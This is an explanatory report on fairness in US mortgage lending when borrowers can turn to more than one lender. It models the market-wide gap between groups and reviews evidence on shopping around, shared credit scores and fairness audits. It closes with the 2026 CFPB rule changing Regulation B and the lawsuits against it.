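Redlining is the practice of lenders avoiding certain neighbourhoods, historically those where Black people lived. Elzayn and colleagues point out that refusing someone a home loan because of the neighbourhood is generally illegal, although a bank may consider the condition of nearby properties or its need to spread loans across an area. A lender can also avoid a neighbourhood without rejecting anyone, by not opening branches or advertising there.

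Suppose one lender serves a whole city, and a second avoids the neighbourhoods where 60 per cent of group 0's good borrowers and 10 per cent of group 1's live. Each lender rejects 10 per cent of the good borrowers it serves in either group, and their mistakes are independent. The share of good borrowers who can use both lenders is 0.4 in group 0 and 0.9 in group 1, so the formula for unequal overlap gives a market gap of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 4.5 percentage points. The gap would be twice as large if the second lender served all of group 1 and none of group 0. An auditor who looked only at the second lender's decisions would find no disparity, because it treats the applicants it serves equally.

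Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act in 1977 to push banks to lend in lower-income and historically excluded neighbourhoods where they take deposits. The Act covers neither mortgage companies nor credit unions, so the lenders it covers now make less than a third of home purchase loans. Richardson, whose organisation campaigns for reinvestment in such neighbourhoods, sees this as a threat to the people most likely to be left out.

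A lender with no obligation to serve a neighbourhood may avoid it, but the lack of an obligation isn't evidence that it does. An online mortgage company has no branches to keep out of a neighbourhood, and it may reach places that banks have left. In 2024, Black people made up 11.7 per cent of adults and took out 8.9 per cent of home purchase loans, while Hispanic people made up 16.8 per cent of adults and took out 17.7 per cent of the loans. Income and wealth also affect these shares, so the shares alone don't show how many lenders each group could use.

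### How many lenders borrowers approach

A group with access to two lenders gains little if its members apply to only one. The best evidence comes from a federal survey of people with new mortgages. In *National Survey of Mortgage Originations Public Use File*, Bilinski, Cannon and colleagues (2025) report that 66 per cent of people who borrowed to buy a home in 2023 had applied to a single lender or broker, 24 per cent to two, and about 10 per cent to three or more. Shopping around has become more common since 2013, when 75 per cent of these borrowers applied to only one. Among people who refinanced, the share applying to only one fell from 84 to 77 per cent.

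These figures somewhat understate how many lenders consider each borrower. In 2023, 44 per cent of home buyers applied through a broker who works with several lenders, so one application could reach more than one lender.

Among 2023 home buyers who applied for a mortgage more than once, 87 per cent gave better terms as a reason. This suggests that a second offer has some value to borrowers, which the market gap does not include. Only 17 per cent said that a lender had turned down an earlier application. Since 34 per cent of all the home buyers applied more than once, this implies that about 6 per cent of all the home buyers went to another lender after a rejection.

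The Federal Housing Finance Agency's *National Survey of Mortgage Originations* (2026) covers only people who got a mortgage. Its organisers sample about 6,000 new loans each quarter and get usable answers for roughly 23 per cent of them. The sample therefore leaves out people who never got a mortgage, whether they gave up after one rejection or were rejected by five lenders.

### Adding partial shopping to the formula

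Gradwohl and colleagues assume that everyone applies to every lender available to them. Relaxing this takes one extra step, which is not in their paper. Let s be the share of group 1's good borrowers who would also apply to the single-group lender, and suppose that this doesn't depend on whether the whole-pool lender rejects them. Those who apply to both lenders get no offer with probability f1·g, and the rest get no offer with probability f1. For the whole group:

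share without an offer = s·f1·g + (1 − s)·f1 = f1(1 − s(1 − g))

Group 0 still has only the whole-pool lender, so the market gap is the difference between this and f0. The table uses the earlier case in which the whole-pool lender is harsher on group 1, with f0 = 0.10, f1 = 0.20 and g = 0.5. Gaps are in percentage points. Before the adjustment, group 0 is ahead in every row except the last, where the groups are level. After it, group 1 is ahead in every row.

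| Share who try the second lender, s | Gap before | Gap after levelling up | Gap after levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.34 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Levelling down creates a 10-point gap where there was none if everyone shops, but cuts the gap from 8 points to 2 if only a fifth do (s = 0.2). As s rises, levelling down switches from helping to harming at 0.5, and levelling up at about 0.67. In this formula, low shopping has the same effect as a stricter single-group lender. At s = 0.2, group 1 does exactly as well as if everybody applied and that lender rejected 90 per cent of good borrowers.

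Levelling down can narrow the gap without helping either group. With s at 0.2, the share of good borrowers who have an offer falls from 90 to 80 per cent in group 0 and stays at 82 per cent in group 1.

The right value of s is the share of people rejected by the whole-pool lender who try again, because only they need another lender. The row for 0.34 matches a different figure, the share of all home buyers in the survey who applied more than once, so it doesn't show that adjustment is mostly safe. If s is 0.8, adjustment widens the gap whether the lender levels up or down.

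No survey measures that share directly, but a rough comparison suggests it isn't tiny. Richardson puts the denial rate for home purchases at about 7 per cent. If about 6 per cent of successful buyers had first been rejected, many rejected buyers must have found a loan elsewhere. The comparison is crude because the two figures have different denominators and people may count an informal refusal as a rejection. It also covers all rejected buyers, whereas s covers only those who would repay, and it isn't broken down by group.

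People can also drop out before they apply to any lender. Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that minority applicants may get less help with applications and that lenders may discourage them from applying. Richardson argues that high prices and interest rates increasingly keep less wealthy buyers from applying. If researchers count only applicants, neither the market gap nor a lender's false-negative rate includes these people.

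### Shared scores and shared software

When a rejected borrower does try again, the next lender may use the same credit score, software and limits. Many lenders run applications through an automated underwriting system, which recommends a decision based on a statistical model of default. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter is the most common one in the data of Elzayn and colleagues. Its inputs include credit history, liquid savings and housing costs relative to income. Lenders that plan to sell their loans to Fannie Mae have a strong reason to follow the software's recommendations. If the software underrates a certain kind of good borrower, two such lenders will probably both reject them.

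Limits that lenders share have a similar effect. Richardson found that lenders gave high debt relative to income as a reason for 42 per cent of home purchase denials in 2025, up from 35 per cent in 2021. Most lenders refuse a conventional loan when debt payments would take more than half of a buyer's income, unless another part of the application makes up for it. A buyer above that limit who would have repaid is a false negative at nearly all of them.

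Lenders may be starting to use different credit scores. The regulator and the two government-sponsored companies released past data on VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T to help lenders adopt these newer scores, according to MBA NewsLink's *MBA Statement on FHFA and GSEs' Release of Historical Credit Score Data*. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside Mortgage Trends* (2026) reported that Rocket Mortgage, one of the largest lenders, had begun using VantageScore 4.0 by May 2026. Two lenders that use different scores should disagree about applicants somewhat more often. But both scores draw on credit bureau records, so someone with a thin or mistaken record could do badly on either.

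Lenders already disagree about the same applicants. Elzayn and colleagues searched the HMDA data for clusters of nearly identical applications, and estimate that more than 92 per cent of these clusters belong to one person applying several times. Some of these people got an approval from one lender and a rejection from another on practically the same application. Among those who took out a loan and later defaulted, only about 15 per cent had received approval on every application.

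That figure overstates how common split decisions are. The researchers left out withdrawn applications, and a buyer who is approved early can withdraw the other application. They also had to leave out applicants whom every lender rejected, since nobody can observe whether those people would have repaid. The split decisions therefore show that lenders' mistakes don't overlap completely, but not how much they overlap.

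An adjustment can widen or narrow the gap depending on how much the two lenders' rejections overlap. In the table's row for s = 0.8, where the second lender rejects half of the good borrowers whom the first rejected, levelling down widened the gap from 2 points to 8. If shared software raised that share to 80 per cent, the same adjustment would cut the gap from 6.8 points to 3.2.

### Which group the mistakes fall on

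All these calculations assume the whole-pool lender is harsher on group 1. If it is harsher on group 0, adjusting it narrows the gap however many people shop around, so a regulator needs to know which group lenders wrongly reject more often. The CFPB reports that lenders denied 16.6 per cent of Black applicants and 5.8 per cent of non-Hispanic White applicants for conventional home purchase loans in 2023. Denial rates alone can't settle the question, because they mix applicants who would have repaid with applicants who would not.

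Elzayn and colleagues started with 211.8 million mortgage applications from 2004 to 2023 that lenders had approved or denied. They linked approved applications to repayment records, which gave them 39.3 million loans issued up to 2021. They counted a borrower as defaulting if payments fell at least 90 days behind within two years. They then compared groups on six measures of fairness, one of which, equalized odds, has two parts.

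| Measure | What it compares | Result for Black and White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Denial rates | Lenders denied Black applicants more often |
| Predictive parity | Default rates among borrowers | 8.3% for Black borrowers, 2.3% for White borrowers |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rates among people with both an approval and a rejection | Higher for Black borrowers |
| Equalized odds: people who repaid | Share with every application approved | 6 points lower for Black borrowers |
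| Equalized odds: people who defaulted | Share with every application approved | About equal |
| Conditional statistical parity | Denial rates for people with similar finances | Higher for Black applicants, by an amount that varies more than sixfold with the method |
| Representativeness | Share of approvals against share of the lowest-risk applicants | Black applicants slightly over-represented |

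The measure in the fourth row is the closest to equal opportunity. It covers only people who applied more than once and got a loan between 2018 and 2021. Among those who repaid, Black borrowers were more likely to have been rejected before getting the loan.

That sample can't be used to measure the market gap, because everyone in it found a lender, so the gap is zero by construction. The result would also change if one group filed more applications per person, since each extra application is another chance of rejection. Elzayn and colleagues explicitly leave aside fairness across several decision-makers, which Dwork and Ilvento study.

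The marginal outcome test seems to suggest the opposite. If lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard, Black borrowers who barely qualified for a loan should default less than their White counterparts, but they default more. Both results can be true. A lender with one cut-off for everyone will wrongly reject more good borrowers in a group where more people look risky, even if it judges each person's risk correctly. Elzayn and colleagues show that a lender who decided purely on accurate estimates of default risk would generally fail equal opportunity. Such a lender would pass the marginal outcome test, but actual lenders fail it. One of the researchers' explanations is that lenders underestimate the risk of Black applicants. In the study's data, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at every credit score.

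If Black borrowers also have fewer lenders to turn to, as the pattern of FHA lending makes plausible, the typical whole-pool lender is harsher on group 0. Adjusting that lender should narrow the market gap. Reversing the earlier rates gives an f0 of 0.20 and an f1 of 0.10. If a fifth of group 1 also applies to a second lender that rejects half, levelling up cuts the gap from 11 points to 1. This case is more hopeful than the one Gradwohl and colleagues constructed, and probably more realistic for race in American mortgages. But it relies on an average over thousands of lenders, and an individual lender could still be harsher on the group with more options.

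The audit of an online lending platform by Coots and colleagues shows how hard it is to infer a lender's direction from other measures. They compared the yearly return on three-year loans made to each group in 2019, which should be about the same if a lender prices risk accurately. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 per cent, against 9.1 per cent for women. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but this doesn't explain the differences, because its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The platform had estimated race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names, since lenders aren't allowed to collect either for personal loans.

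Part of the cause is probably the error described earlier, in which the platform underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. This error makes the platform more lenient towards Black applicants and stricter towards women than it would be with accurate estimates. But it may still wrongly reject Black applicants as often as White ones, or more often. If it put someone's chance of default at 32 per cent when the true figure was 35, a bank that lends only below 30 per cent would still turn that person away, and 65 out of 100 such people would have repaid. Women may likewise have a lower false-negative rate than men despite the error, because they default less often. The audit therefore doesn't show which group the platform wrongly rejects more often.

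## Adjusting and auditing lenders with the whole market in view

A lender can measure its own mistakes more easily than it can find out who else would lend to the people it rejects. Remedies for the market gap differ in how much a lender must know about its competitors, and American law limits which remedies it may use.

### Aiming at the market gap itself

The whole-pool lender could set its false-negative rates to close the market gap instead of making them equal. When the two lenders' mistakes are independent, the share of good borrowers without an offer is f0 in group 0 and f1·g in group 1. The gap is therefore zero when:

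f0 = f1·g

If the single-group lender rejects half of the good borrowers who apply to it, a whole-pool lender that rejects 10 per cent of good borrowers in group 0 has to reject 20 per cent in group 1 to keep the groups' market-wide rejection rates equal. Under this joint adjustment, the whole-pool lender fails equal opportunity by design, because its two rates differ by f1(1 − g), or 10 percentage points here. An auditor who examined this lender alone would tell it to equalise them, which would create a gap between the groups across the market.

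The right rates also change whenever the single-group lender changes its standards or closes. The table keeps f0 at 0.10 and f1 at 0.20 in both cases.

| Single-group lender | g | Good borrowers in group 1 without an offer | Market gap | f1 that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes more lenient | 0.25 | 5% | 5 points, group 1 ahead | 0.40 |
| Stays the same | 0.50 | 10% | 0 points | 0.20 |
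| Becomes stricter | 0.75 | 15% | 5 points, group 0 ahead | 0.13 |
| Closes | 1.00 | 20% | 10 points, group 0 ahead | 0.10 |

Sometimes no value of f1 is high enough to equalise good borrowers' chances of an offer across the two groups. If g were 0.05, 95 per cent of good mortgage holders would have an offer even if the whole-pool lender rejected every mortgage holder, compared with 90 per cent of good borrowers in group 0. The whole-pool lender would have to lower f0 instead.

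In practice the lender needs to know more than g. If the lenders' mistakes overlap, it needs h, the share of its own wrongly rejected mortgage holders whom the other lender also rejects. Some of the people it wrongly rejects will also never apply to the other lender. Credit bureau records can show that a rejected applicant tried another lender and whether a new loan followed, but not whether someone who never got the loan would have repaid it.

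Joint adjustment can also close the gap between groups by making one of them worse off. Suppose f0 and f1 are both 0.10 and g is 0.5, so 10 per cent of good borrowers in group 0 and 5 per cent in group 1 get no offer. Raising f1 to 0.20 closes the gap by leaving another 5 per cent of good borrowers in group 1 without an offer, and nobody in group 0 gains. Cutting f0 to 0.05 also closes it, by giving 5 per cent of good borrowers in group 0 their first offer. Both solutions satisfy the formula equally well, so a regulator would have to specify which one it wants.

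### A floor under approvals

A regulator could instead require the whole-pool lender to approve at least 90 per cent of good borrowers in each group. Poor predictions about mortgage holders would then give the lender no reason to turn away good borrowers in group 0. Even without any information about the single-group lender, the regulator would know that the market gap couldn't exceed 10 percentage points, because at most 10 per cent of good borrowers in either group could be without an offer.

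In the income-band example, the whole-pool lender approves 88 per cent of good borrowers in group 0 and 81 per cent in group 1. The cheapest way to reach 90 per cent in both groups is to approve some applicants from the second income band, chosen by lottery. If the lender can use group membership, it needs to approve about a quarter of the second band in group 0 and two-thirds in group 1; otherwise it has to approve two-thirds in both.

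| | Before | 90% floor, separate rules | 90% floor, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers in group 0 with an offer | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| Good borrowers in group 1 with an offer | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Market gap | 7.0 points | 4.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Extra defaulters approved | | 21 | 46 |
| Change in profit | | −$6,000 | −$18,500 |

Group 1's figure doesn't change because the single-group lender already approves everyone in its second band. All of the improvement in access therefore goes to group 0. But the lender earns less, and the extra borrowers who default damage their credit records.

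As with equal opportunity, a lender could also meet the floor among its past borrowers and miss it among the people who actually apply.

### Lower cut-offs for lower-income areas

*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, provides some evidence from real credit scores on what levelling up might cost. It studies people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, defined as census tracts where the median income is below 80 per cent of the figure for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if the tract is outside one.

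The researchers used credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021 to predict who would avoid falling 90 days behind on any account over two years. They trained a logistic regression and a more flexible model built from many decision trees, and tested each on later years. With the same cut-off for everyone, creditworthy people in lower-income areas were about 6 percentage points less likely to pass than creditworthy people elsewhere, because the scores were less accurate in lower-income areas.

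Setting a lower cut-off for those areas greatly reduced the difference but also passed more people who later defaulted. Meursault and colleagues found that this trade-off improved when a lender introduced the separate cut-offs together with a better model.

The records cover people with a credit file whether or not they applied for a particular loan, which avoids part of the problem of learning only from approved applicants. But paying existing debts on time isn't the same as repaying a new loan, and the study looks at a single cut-off rule without accounting for who else would lend. If people in lower-income areas also have fewer lenders, they are group 0, and a lower cut-off for them should narrow the market gap.

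### Better predictions and more lenders

More accurate classifiers reduce the need for a second lender. Gradwohl and colleagues show that when two lenders serve everyone, satisfy equal opportunity and each have a false-negative rate of b, the largest possible market gap is b, if b is at most 0.5. They conclude that training more accurate classifiers is one way to reduce the gap.

When access is unequal, the gap between the groups can shrink or grow depending on which lender improves. Once the whole-pool lender has equalised its error rates across groups at f, the gap is f(1 − g) if the lenders' mistakes are independent, where g is the single-group lender's error rate. If both rates are 0.20, the gap is 16 points. Halving the whole-pool lender's rate cuts the gap to 8 points, but halving the single-group lender's rate widens it to 18. Mortgage holders (group 1) gain from the single-group lender's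 improvement and nobody loses, so it would be perverse to discourage it. But better data held only by that lender will not help group 0.

The most direct remedy is a second lender for group 0. If a new lender served only group 0 and made mistakes as often as the existing single-group lender, the market gap would fall to zero while the whole-pool lender still satisfied equal opportunity. Good borrowers in group 0 would gain offers, and no one in group 1 would lose any. Unlike joint adjustment, this doesn't require the whole-pool lender to treat anyone more harshly.

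The existing single-group lender could also start lending to group 0, but its current classifier would approve too many people in that group who default. The lender would first need loan records from group 0, which it can only get by lending to that group.

### Adjustments that are safe whatever the other lender does

A lender that knows little about its competitor might look for an adjustment that can't make lending less fair. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, solved a related problem in which the other decision maker is a person who may ignore an algorithm's advice. They wanted advice that never makes the combined decisions less fair than the person's own, whichever recommendations the person follows.

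They prove that advice has this property only if it meets three conditions. Compared with the human decision maker's existing treatment, it must be at least as favourable to every kind of person in the worse-treated group and no more favourable to anyone in the better-treated group. It must also not create a larger gap in the opposite direction.

Ge and colleagues tested the idea on criminal sentencing in Virginia, where a tool introduced in 2002 advised judges on which offenders were unlikely to reoffend. They estimated each judge's earlier habits from 15,106 cases and simulated the effect of different kinds of advice on 7,327 later ones. Advice that was fair in isolation made the decisions of 14 per cent of the 170 judges less fair, and the most accurate advice did so for 54 per cent. Advice designed to be safe did so for only two judges, by a negligible amount. The simulation assumes judges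 would follow the new advice in the same pattern as they followed the actual tool.

The guarantee severely limits what advice can be given. If a person already treats both groups equally, the only safe advice is to repeat that person's decisions. In some situations, no advice can be safe, fair in isolation and at least as accurate as the person's own decisions. Under these conditions, the advice can also never help the better-treated group.

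The two-lender model gives a clear answer to the question Ge and colleagues ask, although they do not study two lenders, and a borrower who needs an offer from only one of them is in a different position from a defendant before one judge. Suppose the whole-pool lender doesn't know h and changes its decisions without changing h. The market gap is |f0 − f1·h|.

If the lender is harsher on group 0, cutting f0 to the level of f1 narrows the gap at every value of h. If it is harsher on group 1, which has more options, the gap is already zero when h equals f0/f1. A change that never widens the gap must keep it at zero there, so it must preserve the ratio of f0 to f1. Only equal proportional cuts in both rates do this. For example, halving rates of 0.10 and 0.20 halves the gap whatever the other lender does, but f1 is still twice f0. The lender therefore can't reach equal opportunity through changes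 guaranteed not to widen the gap unless it cuts both rates to zero.

### When only some firms take part

In a larger market, several lenders may serve everyone while only some adjust, and applicants may respond by changing where they apply. The job-market simulation by Dai and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In each round, 1,250 people enter, each applicant chooses one employer, and each of the 50 employers hires 10 people. One group's scores are 0.3 standard deviations lower on average.

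When applicants chose employers at random, progress was proportional to the number of fair employers (those that balanced their hires between the groups). This was no longer true when applicants learned which employers were more likely to hire their group and applied there more often. In one version, the disadvantaged group made up a quarter of the population, and fair employers matched that share in their hiring. Getting 80 per cent of employers to take part then produced about half of the possible benefit. When the group made up half of the population, the first 80 per cent of employers to take part produced no benefit.

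This happens because members of the disadvantaged group apply to fair employers and other people apply to the remaining employers, who then hire even fewer people from the disadvantaged group than before.

Results improved when fair employers matched the mix of their own applicants instead of the population's. When the disadvantaged group made up 25 per cent of the population, the market reached full parity once about 30 per cent of employers took part. But the disadvantaged group then applied only to those employers and the others hired nobody from it, so workplaces were segregated even though the market as a whole looked fair.

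Employers in this model have a fixed number of jobs, so the percentages don't carry over to lending, but the movement of applicants probably does. If one of several whole-pool lenders became stricter on mortgage holders to close the market gap, mortgage holders would have a reason to apply to its rivals. The change in applicants could then alter the lender's false-negative rates without any further change to its classifier. Dai and colleagues conclude that an auditor may not be able to judge one firm without also evaluating its competitors.

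### How American lenders test for discrimination

Current practice is far from that. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how American financial institutions test their models. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated unit for this work.

Lenders typically start by rating how much a model could affect customers. Reviewers check its inputs for protected characteristics and close substitutes for them. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve loans, they also compare outcomes between groups. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's and is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity. Outside mortgage lending, most lenders estimate applicants' race. The platform that Coots and colleagues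 audited did this too.

If the disparity is large, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1 or 2 per cent of the best performance. Others accept no loss of performance. The business side usually makes the final decision, and one employee told the researchers that lenders don't think they have to make "unprofitable decisions". Lenders would therefore probably adopt a costly approval floor only if they had to.

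Regulators can examine a lender without waiting for a complaint, and interviewees said these examinations influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits did. Yet regulators had set no official measure of disparity and no limit on how much performance a lender should give up to reduce it. The interviews don't cover smaller institutions or state regulators, and they predate the 2026 change in federal rules.

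None of the tests that Black and colleagues describe combines the decisions of two or more lenders. The examinations also don't cover companies that sell credit scores, even though a shared score is one of the most likely reasons for two lenders to reject the same good borrower. Examiners are probably best placed to run a market-wide audit, since they can already inspect confidential records at many lenders. They would have to match applicants across those lenders and then estimate which of those rejected would have repaid.

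### Why public mortgage data can't give the market gap

Researchers outside government can use the public HMDA records, but these don't show whether borrowers repaid, so researchers can't identify the people the market gap compares. The records also don't name applicants, which makes it hard to tell whether someone rejected by one lender got a loan from another.

Suppose that 100 people in each group apply for loans and 80 in each group get an offer from at least one lender, so the records show no difference between the groups. Suppose also that 70 of those 80 would repay in each group, but that 15 of the 20 people without an offer would have repaid in group 0 and only 5 of the 20 in group 1. Then 70 of the 85 good borrowers in group 0 have an offer (82 per cent), compared with 70 of 75 in group 1 (93 per cent), which is a market gap of 11 percentage points.

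Linking the applications to repayment records, as Elzayn and colleagues did, would show the 70 in each group but not the 15 and the 5. Without further information, the share of good borrowers with an offer could be anywhere from 78 to 100 per cent in either group.

An auditor could narrow that range by looking at how rejected applicants pay their other debts, using credit bureau data like those in the Philadelphia study. Those data contain no race, income or loan decisions, so the auditor would have to link them to lenders' files. Lenders could also approve a small random sample of the people they would normally reject and see who repays. That would give better evidence, but some of those borrowers would default.

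### Separate cut-offs and the law

Two federal laws cover discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 applies to all kinds of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies to housing, including home loans. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral policy that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification.

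Separate cut-offs by race or sex therefore risk a claim of disparate treatment, even if the lender wants to help the group that fares worse. Joint adjustment carries the same risk, as does an approval floor that the lender meets with separate rules. Meursault and colleagues consider it unclear whether the law would permit even their area-based cut-offs, since regulators usually treat location as a proxy for protected characteristics. Having a mortgage is not a protected characteristic under ECOA, so separate cut-offs for the two groups in the Lending Club experiment would carry less legal risk than separate cut-offs for the groups they stand for.

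Fear of such claims also affects how lenders search for fairer models. Black and colleagues found that many lenders keep race and sex data away from the people who build models. Some developers learn only that their model failed a test and that they must change it. One lender gives its developers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they may use it, because repeated queries might reveal the underlying data.

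### The 2026 federal rule

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that changed Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The rule took effect on 21 July. Each of its three main changes affects whether people in group 0 can find a second lender.

The rule removes disparate impact, also known as the effects test, from the regulation. Under that test, people could challenge a policy that doesn't mention race, such as accepting only mortgage holders, if it excluded far more Black applicants than White ones and the lender couldn't justify it.

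It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. Under the official text, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging others. The ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they chose where to advertise or open branches, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents opponents of the rule.

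The third change restricts special purpose credit programs, which are the closest thing in American law to a second lender for group 0. A for-profit lender could previously limit such a program to people who shared a protected characteristic if it had a written plan and showed that these people would probably be refused credit, or offered worse terms, under its usual standards. Lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, and for-profit lenders face additional requirements, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that this "practically eliminates" for-profit programs for historically underserved groups. The bureau has also withdrawn its 2020 guidance on setting up such programs, calling it outdated, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program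 Guidelines*.

The bureau bases its main argument about disparate impact on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws on employment and housing, partly because those laws refer to the effects of a practice. The bureau finds no such language in ECOA and points out that the original regulation relied entirely on congressional reports. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a legal blog commentary, welcomes the rule as a return to the statute's text and to practical compliance.

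Opponents reply that Congress, regulators and courts have accepted disparate impact under ECOA for fifty years. *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint in the first lawsuit against the rule, makes this argument. The congressional reports support them. A 1976 Senate report, which the bureau quotes, says courts and agencies are "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The dispute is therefore largely about whether such a report can supply what the statute leaves out, and the Supreme Court has never decided that question for ECOA.

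The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans. The change matters more for unsecured personal loans like Lending Club's, which that law doesn't cover. It may also reduce testing for bias, since lenders told Black and colleagues that they test mainly because regulators expect it. BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders do this testing, joined the first lawsuit because they expect less demand for their services, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

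That lawsuit began in Washington in May 2026. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second challenge in Massachusetts on 29 October. Unless a court sets the rule aside, a for-profit lender that wants to give group 0 a second option will have to define the people it serves by something other than race or sex, such as income or being a first-time buyer.
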